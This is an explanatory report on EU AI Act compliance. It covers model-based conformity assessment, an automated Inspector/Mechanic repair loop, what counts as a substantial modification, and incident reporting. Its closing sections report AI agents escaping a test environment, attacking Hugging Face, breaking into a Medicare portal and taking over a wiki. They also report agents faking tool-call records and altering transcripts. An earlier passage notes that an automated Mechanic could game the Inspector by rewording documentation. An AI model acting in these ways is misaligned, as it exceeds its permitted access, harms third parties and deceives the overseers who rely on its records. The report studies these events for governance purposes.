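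The human readers and the model all had an easier job than a real assessor, because the weakness is stated in the document. A real provider might never have measured the gap, or might have left it out. The researchers' instructions for AIReg-Bench ruled out violations that consist of lies or missing details in the documentation, so a high kappa is not evidence that a model would notice either.

A model that reads a system's documentation also does not test the system itself. The same excerpt gives an error rate below 2.2% for the system's incident labels. To verify this figure for a real system, somebody would have to check a sample of the labels. The researchers interviewed six compliance experts, who confirmed that technical documentation is central to an assessment but also described a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. AIReg-Bench reduces this process to a single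 reading of an excerpt about one article.

Real documentation may also contain far less information. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that classifies a system and lists the requirements it has to meet, but doesn't judge whether the system meets them. They applied it to the public documentation of two open-source programs, one that ranks CVs and one that outlines organs in medical scans. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra searched the documentation for 44 facts that help to determine the risk level. It left 38 unknown for the CV program and 39 for the medical program.

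Most of the five experts accepted every fact the model proposed, so the problem was the documentation, which did not contain the rest. Volunteers and small teams do not write for a regulator, so a commercial provider's documentation should be more complete, but these results suggest that finding what is missing will be a large part of assessing compliance. All five experts considered the CV-ranking program high-risk. Three also considered the medical program high-risk, while one considered it prohibited and one could not tell.

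### What newer models know about the Act

The models in AIReg-Bench date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The evidence on 2026 models mostly concerns their knowledge of the Act. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems 110 questions about the Act as it stood before the summer's amendments. Each question had a list of points that a correct answer must contain. GPT-5.5, given five relevant passages per question, covered every point in 89.4% of its answers.

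Only two of the five specialised assistants beat all the general-purpose systems on the overall score, which rewards brevity, precise citations and speed as well as correctness. On correctness alone, those two were level with GPT-5.5, at 89.1% and 90.3%. All three authors work for regenold, the company that organised the contest, but the result still gives buyers reason to ask what a specialised tool adds to a general model that is given the text of the law.

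The contest also tested whether the systems abandon correct answers under pressure. After a long conversation, the user suggested that the answer might contain hallucinations (invented content) and asked for a new one. GPT-5.5's share of fully correct answers barely changed with supplied passages (89.1%), but fell from 89.1% to 84.8% when it searched the web. GPT-5.5 was steadier than the older chatbot in the study by Tao and colleagues. However, the user did not propose a particular wrong answer, and a provider who insists that its program is not high-risk would apply more pressure.

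Such tests are hard to mark. For example, the question that the systems failed most often was whether an AI system that only structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The expected answer was a clear "no", and the graders rejected "not necessarily" in nearly every case. But such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this failure may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

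Classification from a description is also imperfect. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that a language model with access to legal texts reached an F1 score of 0.87 on prohibited uses and 0.85 on high-risk ones. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.85 means the model misses 15 of every 100 high-risk systems.

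### The Inspector and the Mechanic

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes automating the whole process, including repairs. Marino and Lane, who both worked on Compliance Cards and AIReg-Bench, argue that human assessors cannot keep up with AI systems, regardless of cost. A product may contain dozens of models from outside suppliers, its training data may be too large for anyone to read, and its developers may change it so often that an assessment is out of date by the time it is finished.

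Marino and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate, made for safety components of products, that reviewing the documentation takes one to two and a half days and costs €3,000 to €7,500. By a rough calculation, a company that retrained its model every week and reviewed each version would spend up to 130 working days and €390,000 a year on reviews.

The proposed replacement is a loop:

1. A program called the Inspector regularly examines the system. If it finds a violation, it names the legal provision and the component at fault.
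2. A second program, the Mechanic, chooses a repair. It might correct a dataset, retrain a model or make a model "unlearn" some of its training examples.
3. The Inspector examines the repaired system.
4. The loop continues until the Inspector finds no violation. If that never happens, a controlling program could pause the AI system.

The repaired system should be ready for automatic release, because waiting for a person to test it would slow the process. The Inspector and the Mechanic could belong to different organisations, with an auditor or regulator running the Inspector. Marino and Lane present this design as a blueprint for research and have not built or tested it.

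### Whether an Inspector could work

Automation saves labour once people have set the criteria. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes 43 machine-checkable criteria based on Articles 8 to 15. Checks against these criteria reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. The test covered only two systems, and the criteria reflect the researchers' own reading of the law.

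An Inspector has to go beyond fixed criteria, and Marino and Lane set demanding conditions for the information it receives. The information must be complete, because an Inspector that lacks a relevant fact may find compliance where there is none. At present, the information would often be incomplete. The two open-source programs documented only a few of the 44 facts, and a company that rents a model over the internet may never see its training data. Some facts are not in any file, such as whether recruiters consider the applications that the program ranks low.

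The information must also be current. Marino and Lane consider this technically feasible, and it probably is for logs and model versions, but it is impossible for outcomes that have not happened yet, such as loan defaults.

Finally, the information must be attested, so that the Inspector does not have to rely on a supplier's word. According to Marino and Lane, attestation without direct access to the data or model is an open problem. Signed records and trusted hardware solve only part of this problem, because they cannot show that a supplier's declarations are true.

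Even with perfect information, the Inspector would be more likely to approve a non-compliant system as the loop repeats. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of non-compliant versions, and the Mechanic's repairs keep failing. The loop stops at the first pass, so if the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong approval within ten versions is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Repeating an ordinary drift test until it raises an alarm increases the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

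The Mechanic may also edit the documentation. If the Inspector mainly reads documents, the easiest way to pass could be to reword a paragraph rather than fix the system. Marino and colleagues warn that human developers could manipulate documentation in this way, and an automatic Mechanic could try thousands of wordings. A different Inspector, or a person, should therefore examine the final version, and the Mechanic should not be able to change a description without changing the system.

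Some cases may also have no agreed answer. Marino and Lane acknowledge that real "gray areas" in compliance would threaten the value of the whole approach. The excerpt with scores of 1, 5 and 5 suggests that such areas exist, although habitual strictness or leniency may explain some of the gap. An Inspector that returns only "compliant" or "non-compliant" would have to adopt one reading of the law without disclosing that another was available.

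Marino and Lane point out that the Inspector can also work without the Mechanic, by alerting human assessors to possible violations. The evidence supports this use much better. A model could read every new version of the documentation overnight, list the missing facts and direct a lawyer to the doubtful passages. Practitioners seem to want something similar. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), which draws on 10 interviews and a survey of 15 people, lists clear sources, data protection and human oversight among the minimum requirements for such tools.

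The lawyer should also read a random sample of the documents that the model scored highly. If the model is as lenient as o3 mini, most of its mistakes will be in those documents, and a lawyer who reads only the flagged ones will miss them.

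## When a change in the system requires a new assessment

After an assessment, providers retrain models, suppliers replace components and employers change settings. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if nobody sells the modified system and the current deployer keeps using it. The AI Act does not require a new assessment after every change.

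### Four questions in the definition

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. Following the analysis in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank on regulation, the definition can be turned into four questions:

1. Has the system changed since it went on the market or into service?
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment?
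3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15?
4. Does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

A change that the provider planned is not a substantial modification. An unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

The word "affect" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Suppose an unplanned update raises the CV-screening program's agreement with recruiters from 90% to 93%. Read literally, the definition covers this update, because the accuracy declared under Article 15 is now wrong. On a narrower reading, a change affects compliance only if the system might no longer meet a requirement, and a more accurate program still meets the accuracy requirement. The European Commission's *Recital 128* supports a low threshold. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance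 and gives a new operating system as an example, although many such changes would not alter the rankings. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot replace their wording.

CERRE prefers a higher threshold for requiring a new assessment. It recommends looking for new functions that raise the risk, and for significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold. There is also a safety argument for a high threshold, since providers may put off improvements if each one leads to a new assessment.

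A new assessment may involve less work than the first one. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification did not affect.

In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since. The Spanish agency AESIA covers the subject in its guide to conformity assessment. Providers can also look at the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines the term in much the same way. The Commission has now issued guidance on that law, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. According to CERRE, the factors in the draft guidance were whether a software update opens new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known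 risks. The method could be applied to the AI Act, but these factors concern only cybersecurity.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article, explains that the Commission treats a modified general-purpose model as "new" if the modification uses about a third of the original's training computation. The test for high-risk systems has no such threshold, and this one would suit it badly because rewriting a language model's instructions takes no training but can change every ranking.

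### Changes that the provider planned

Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed them. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 43(4).

The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A program that adjusts its rankings after every recruiter's decision fits that description. A program that developers retrain every three months fits it less well, because people start each change and can inspect the result before release. The difference may not matter much, since the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes of any kind, and in either case the provider has to write the plan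 before the change.

The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A sentence such as "we will improve the model regularly" would anticipate every update without assessing any of them. A more useful plan for the CV-screening program might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining every three months on the last 12 months of applications |
| Fixed elements | Model design, input fields, tools and intended purpose |
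| Tests before release | At least 88% agreement with recruiters on a fixed set of applications, and limits on differences between groups |
| If a test fails | Keep the old version and refer the result to the compliance team |

The limits should be measured against the version the provider originally assessed. If the plan instead let each version be one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor, eight retrainings could take the program from 90% to 82% without failing a check. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the extra burden.

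Providers have an incentive to write broad plans, because a broad plan means fewer new assessments. For most Annex III systems, no outside body would object to the plan before release.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

An employer that modifies a system can take on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation, the conformity assessment and post-market monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which this happens to a deployer or another third party:

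- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the program to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

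The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's 2026 amendments specify that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. They also make a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. The original company does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

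The roles may change without either company noticing. As CERRE reads the Act, a deployer that modifies a system does not have to notify the original provider, and it is unclear whether the provider must watch for modifications. It is also unclear when ordinary use changes a system's purpose. If HR staff ask a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs but rank the applicants themselves, the employer may or may not have turned the assistant into a recruitment system. Usage logs could show that staff uploaded CVs, but not how much the summaries influenced the ranking.

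### Five changes to a CV-screening program

The table runs five cases through the definition.

| Change | Has the system changed? | Did the provider plan it? | Does it affect compliance? | Does it alter the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining within stated limits | Yes | Yes | The provider has already assessed this | No |
| Supplier's silent model update | Yes | Probably not | Unknown until someone tests it | No |
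| New system prompt | Yes | Depends on the plan | Depends on the wording | Possibly |
| New tool for an agent | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Possibly |
| Different users, same software | Arguably not | No | Possibly | Possibly, if the deployer widened the use |

For the scheduled retraining, a monitoring program can confirm that the developers used the permitted data and that the new version passed its tests. Effects that the plan doesn't mention are harder to assess. CERRE notes that routine retraining may shift performance across demographic groups. Suppose the hiring system still agrees with recruiters 90% of the time, but now shortlists older applicants at 0.80 times the rate of younger ones, down from 0.95. If the plan set no limit on this ratio, someone has to decide whether the change still counts as planned when the provider foresaw the retraining but not this result.

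The company can detect the supplier's silent update by running regular test prompts, and it can measure how far the rankings have moved by rerunning a fixed set of applications. Even if the company planned for new model versions on condition that it tests each one before use, a silent update breaks that condition because the new model ranks applicants before anyone has tested it. The company must then decide whether the effect on compliance is large enough to require a new assessment. Article 25(4) requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information the company needs, which gives the company a basis for requesting notice of such updates.

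A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives with every request. Software can compare the old and new text word by word, but the size of an edit doesn't show how much it matters. In a recruitment system, "give reasons in at most 100 words" and "treat career gaps as a sign of low commitment" are both one-line edits, but only the second would probably disadvantage mothers. Tests would show this effect only if some of the test applications came from people with career gaps. Someone who understands both recruitment and the law therefore needs to read the new text.

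Changing a system's settings raises a similar problem. In another of CERRE's examples, an employer uses the vendor's own interface to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The risk may change even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor arguably foresaw such changes because it offered the interface, but that argument is weak if the vendor never tested the range of settings it allows.

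Suppose the company gives the program a tool for sending rejection emails. A record of the program's permissions will show the new tool, and a run-time monitor can log each use. Previously, a recruiter looked at every ranking before the employer rejected anyone. If the program can now send the email before a recruiter looks at the ranking, human oversight under Article 14 has changed, and the program's purpose may have changed from ranking applicants to rejecting them. A tool that only books interview rooms would matter less. The provider also has to consider combinations of tools, because a program that can read personal files and send email can leak data in ways that neither tool would allow alone.

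In the last case, the system stays the same while its users change. If more people switching careers apply for shop jobs, drift statistics may show it. The definition of a substantial modification requires a change to the system, so a different mix of applicants probably does not qualify, even if accuracy falls sharply. The provider still has to monitor the system and keep it compliant.

Whether a new assessment is required is less certain if the employer starts using the program for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level shop jobs. CERRE considers this ambiguous because the new use is still recruitment, which falls under the same category in Annex III. A log that records job titles can show the wider use, but a lawyer has to decide whether the instructions limited the program to shop jobs, and whether using unchanged software beyond that limit is a "change to an AI system".

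A change to one system can also make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set the alarm thresholds for patients on the ward. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program now receives estimates outside the range for which its provider validated it, and may perform worse. Probably neither provider has made a substantial modification, because the definition applies to each system separately.

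### Whether it is still the same system

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats substantial modification as a legal answer to the old philosophical question of when an object that changes over time stops being the same object. Its example is a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full new assessment.

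Under Ferrario's test, a system stays the same over time if three things do:

- its function, such as sorting patients;
- its "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements that it has to meet in its setting, such as accuracy and fairness;
- its "trustworthiness level", a combined measure of how well it meets them.

The fairness constraints and new explanations altered the triage program's profile. It therefore became a new system, unless the provider had planned the changes.

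Taken strictly, the test is more demanding than the Act, because any measurable improvement would change the level and so make it a different system. A combined measure can also miss a loss of fairness when accuracy improves. Ferrario's practical recommendation, which does not depend on the test, is that providers describe the intended purpose precisely enough for others to check. Such a description would have settled whether "entry-level shop jobs" was a limit.

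Ferrario also asks when two copies count as the same system. The triage provider has sold licences to 12 institutions, and if each adjusts its own copy, test results from one may not apply to the rest. He argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding this.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) covers updates that need no new assessment. Update opacity occurs when users cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Suppose a recruiter has learned from experience that a score above 70 usually means a strong applicant. After a permitted retraining, similar applicants score about 62. The new version may be more accurate, but the recruiter's decisions could get worse until somebody explains the change.

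Ferrario and Hatherley consider the Act's trigger too coarse to solve this problem. They reject announcing every update because that would overload users. They propose informing each group of users when a change passes a threshold that matters for how that group relies on the system. The recruiter would hear about the shift in scores but not about a new software library. A program could send the notices, but people would have to choose the thresholds.

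Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out a more basic obstacle in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which is that when an agent's behaviour drifts while it runs, there is no new release to compare with the old one. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in untraceable ways. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

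Ferrario thinks the Act already contains a workable test for change over time, but that applying it requires better documentation. Ferrario and Hatherley would add information for users. If Nannini and colleagues are right, neither remedy would be enough for an agent with untraceable drift, because its provider could not show that the agent in use still matches the one it assessed. But drift may be traceable in an agent that logs its memory, instructions and tool calls, even if nobody can predict its next action, and such an agent might still be able to comply.

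### The US plan for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application for approval. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, one part of the underlying framework specifies the changes the manufacturer expects to make, and another sets out the methods and controls for making them safely. The manufacturer must also monitor how the device performs in use.

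The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs et al., 2024) explains that once the agency has approved a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without seeking approval again. The plan may cover retraining, a different model architecture, compatibility with new scanners, and small extensions such as an additional patient group. It cannot cover a new intended use or changes that introduce new risks.

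González and colleagues present the US and EU approaches as largely alike. This is fair for medical devices, because an independent body normally assesses the device in Europe too. But the CV-screening company can write and approve its own plan, then decide whether each update falls within it.

Neither system defines when a model has got better or worse. González and colleagues therefore recommend that manufacturers decide before approval which metrics they will use, how they will weigh them, how they will collect test cases, and which statistical test will identify a substantial change. They should also decide what to do if a new version works better for some patients and worse for others, a decision that recruitment companies also need to make about applicants.

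There is little evidence on how the plans work in practice. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. The figure predates the final guidance, so it illustrates the problem the plans are meant to solve but does not show how many manufacturers use them or whether patients benefit. The figure is likely low partly because approvals are slow and expensive. In Europe, only seven of 35 certification bodies in a July 2023 survey offered an audit within a year. Requiring a new assessment too readily therefore also creates a safety risk, because hospitals keep using old models while their scanners and patients change.

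### Confining an agent's changes to logged edits

A plan is harder to write for an agent that modifies itself. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes that agents used in bank lending change only their "harness", which consists of their written instructions, the rules for calling tools and the way they combine standard checks. The language model's weights stay fixed. A reviewer can then read, test and reverse each adaptation.

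The design works as follows:

1. The system groups the agent's recent visible errors by type.
2. It proposes small edits to the check that caused them, such as a different threshold.
3. If three rounds of small edits fail, it tries replacing the whole check with another from a fixed library.
4. A gate tests each proposed edit on past cases and writes the result to a hash-chained log before anything goes into use.

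The gate applies two conditions. To measure the improvement, it calculates

g = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of cases that the current version gets wrong and the edited version gets right, c is the reverse, and n is the number of cases in which that type of error could occur. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for g must be above zero. In addition, the edit may spoil no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version handles correctly.

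An edit that the gate rejected shows why it needs both conditions. The simulated agent screens alerts about company owners who appear, for example, on official lists or in negative news reports. After a change in the rules, the agent raised too many false alarms, and the system proposed ignoring the official lists. This edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4 among 4,561 cases, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it made 864 of 6,696 previously correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, mostly by clearing owners whom the agent should have flagged.

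Akhtyamov ran 90 simulations covering three kinds of rule change. For comparison, he replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit that produced fewer visible errors in recent cases.

| Control | Edits proposed | Edits accepted | Harmful edits accepted | Runs that missed over 10% of true flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Simpler check | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |
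| Full gate with outdated answers | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler check failed because analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. An edit that stopped the agent from flagging people therefore seemed to reduce errors. In one set of runs, false alarms fell to 2.0%, as low as with the correct rule, so a bank that monitored only false alarms would have judged the edit a success, even though the agent missed 79.7% of the owners it should have flagged.

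The last row shows how much the method depends on people. When the past cases were still labeled under the old rule, the gate rejected every edit, including the correct one, which it rejected 470 times. Someone first has to write the new legal rule as code and use it to relabel the cases. If that person misunderstands the rule, the system will adapt to the misunderstood version.

Even with the right answers, the gate was sometimes too strict. For the largest structural rule change, it blocked the correct replacement in half of the runs. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% solved this without letting any harmful edits through.

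The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhtyamov checked for harm on cases drawn from the same stream as those the gate used, so an edit that passed one set would nearly always pass the other. All the data were synthetic, and neither the agent nor the program proposing edits was a language model. The library also contained the correct replacement from the start. The experiment shows that the gate can choose well from a short list, but not that it could handle free text from a language model.

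Akhtyamov suggests that a provider could include the permitted edits, the library and the gate's conditions in the technical documentation, so that later changes count as determined in advance under Article 43(4). This is plausible for a threshold with seven possible values, because the provider can test them all before release. It is much less convincing if the agent can rewrite its instructions freely, because nobody can assess every possible text, and some texts would alter the agent's purpose. The design also does not check for discrimination or protect against a supplier changing a hosted model beneath the harness.

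US banks have no official template for this either. Akhtyamov notes that the banking regulators' revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Systems already on the market

The exemption for systems sold before the high-risk rules apply uses a different test, "significant changes in their designs". Under the European Union's amended Article 111(2), the test covers only changes made once the rules apply. A company could therefore redesign its CV-screening program and sell one copy in November 2027, just before the deadline, and still be exempt.

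The four questions about substantial modification do not fit an older program well. If it has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, the provider has no assessed version to compare it with and no approved plan to cover later changes. The transition rule also mentions design but not purpose, so it is unclear what happens if an employer uses an unchanged program for a new purpose.

Retraining is another uncertain case because it changes the model's weights but may leave the architecture, inputs and code as they were. The recital to the amendment does not make clear whether that changes the design. One sentence protects further sales "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", while another removes the protection only after a "significant change". A provider that retrains every quarter could cite the second sentence, but an authority could cite the first.

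A provider that wants to use the exemption should therefore keep a signed copy of the program, its settings and its documentation as they were just before the deadline. Software can then list every later difference, and the provider's lawyers can decide which differences concern the design. The rule also gives providers a reason to avoid changing old designs. If a company can fix a biased program only by redesigning it, the redesign may bring the program under the full requirements for the first time. Discrimination law may still require the company to act.

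## From an alert to an incident report or a recall

Some faults harm people before anyone can determine whether the system needs a new assessment. The provider then has to stop the harm, find the cause and decide whom to tell.

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and the CV-screening company releases a new version in February 2028. On Monday 6 March, its fairness monitor shows that applicants over 50 now reach employers' shortlists half as often as before. Software can do much of the work that follows, but people also have a decision to make at each step.

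| Step | What software can do | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Calculate whether chance could explain the fall; list the employers affected | Whether to stop the program during the investigation |
| Preserving records | Copy and time-stamp logs, model and settings; suspend automatic deletion | What else to keep, such as staff emails |
| Finding the cause | Run the same applications through the old and new versions | Whether the fault harmed anyone |
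| Reportability | Collect the evidence for each part of the legal definition | Whether the harm is serious, or somebody's fundamental rights were infringed |
| Notice | Draft the report and count the days | Which date starts the count |
| Correction | Restore the old version; alert customers | Whether the repair is sufficient, and what to offer rejected applicants |

### Triage and the search for a cause

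Many alarms are false, so the company checks this one first. But if it keeps the program running until it is certain, more applicants may lose their chance at a job.

A correct alert is useless if nobody acts on it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. About 700 agents took part. In a letter to OpenAI, US congressman Greg Casar writes that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that evaluations continued both times. Casar is pressing OpenAI for answers, but he based this part of his letter on published reports about the incident.

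Investigators also found that agents had faked records of tool calls and tried to alter transcripts. An investigation should therefore start from records that the system under suspicion could not write to. These records may also matter in court. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore notes that people affected by a data breach could use discovery or a subpoena to obtain information.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, which governs incident reports, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with the need to stop the harm quickly. The CV-screening company can avoid most of the conflict by saving a complete copy of the faulty version before it restores the old one. It can't copy a language model that it rents from a supplier, but it can save the model's answers to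 a fixed set of applications.

By Friday 10 March, the engineers have found that an update to the part of the program that reads CVs drops every job that began before 2000, so older applicants appear to have less experience. When the engineers rerun the February applications on the old version, 140 more applicants over 50 reach a shortlist. They can use the rerun to measure the fault's effect on the rankings, but they can't tell from it who would have been hired, because recruiters choose from the shortlist.

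### What counts as a serious incident

The company now has to decide whether it must report the fault. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the text of the duty and the definition on which it depends. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
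- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for the CV-screening program because a recruiter makes the final choice. The company therefore cannot dismiss the incident just because its program only ranks people.

The third result is the hardest to establish. EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring, but employers can justify some differences in treatment, so a halved shortlisting rate does not prove an infringement. Here the cause is a programming error, which nobody would defend as a fair way to choose staff. If the new version had given more weight to recent training, the employer might argue that the job required it. The company would have to decide within days whether that argument holds, although a court could take years to settle it.

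The definition also sets no minimum scale for infringements. It requires harm to health or property to be "serious" but does not require this of an infringement of rights, so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection could be enough.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. The Commission tried to clarify them in draft guidance in September 2025. The draft sets out the conditions for a serious incident, provides a reporting template and deals with overlaps with other EU laws (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

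That is also the start date printed with Article 73. However, the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, as for medical devices, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

### Which event starts the clock

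Article 73 sets both a duty to report immediately and a final deadline. The duty usually begins when the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the serious incident. The deadline runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | When the provider must report | Final deadline after awareness |
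|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | Immediately after finding a causal link or its reasonable likelihood | 15 days |
| Death | Immediately after establishing or suspecting a causal link | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days |

The CV-screening company found a likely link on 10 March, so if it regards the result as an infringement, it must report then rather than wait for the fifteenth day. The final deadline is less clear because it depends on when the company became aware of the incident. If that was when the alarm sounded on 6 March, the deadline is 21 March. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so the company could argue that it became aware on 10 March and has until 25 March. That argument is reasonable in this case, but a company could also use it to postpone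 its deadline by delaying its investigation. A program can calculate the deadline once somebody has chosen the starting date.

The deadline for reporting a widespread infringement is only two days. The term roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If the company sells its program across Europe, this shorter deadline may apply, and it may have expired before the engineers found the fault.

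Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the purposes in the draft guidance include early warning for authorities and timely correction, which this approach fits. The company could report the fall in the shortlisting rate, state that the cause is still under investigation, and add the rest later. A language model could draft both reports from the saved records, but someone has to check that the draft does not present a suspicion as a finding.

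An employer that uses the system is a deployer, and a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If recruiters had noticed missing jobs in CVs on 1 March and said nothing, the company would have had no warning until its fairness monitor raised an alert five days later.

### The Medicare breach: 83 days from event to notice

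A 2026 breach in Australia shows where such delays occur. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
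| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability. |

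The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials.

Of the 83 days before the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another 29 passed before it told the agency. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the longer delay, because the deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach. To detect the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to check its agents' actions while they ran, instead of searching the records weeks later.

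In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Fischer and Presta (2026) find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the definitions in state law.

| Law | Time limit | Application to the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Usually 15 days at most | None: this was an internal agent, not a high-risk system on the EU market. |
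| AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | Without undue delay | Doubtful: none of the four listed results clearly occurred. |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Doubtful: its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | None: both take effect at the beginning of 2027. |

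The attack on Hugging Face raised the same doubt under Article 55. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to Fischer and Presta, it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that the Commission has said a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company in doubt therefore has some reason to report anyway.

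Without a clear duty to report, a company decides when to disclose an incident. Nolan reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about another group of agents, which had taken over a German wiki. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. According to Fischer and Presta, it also admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

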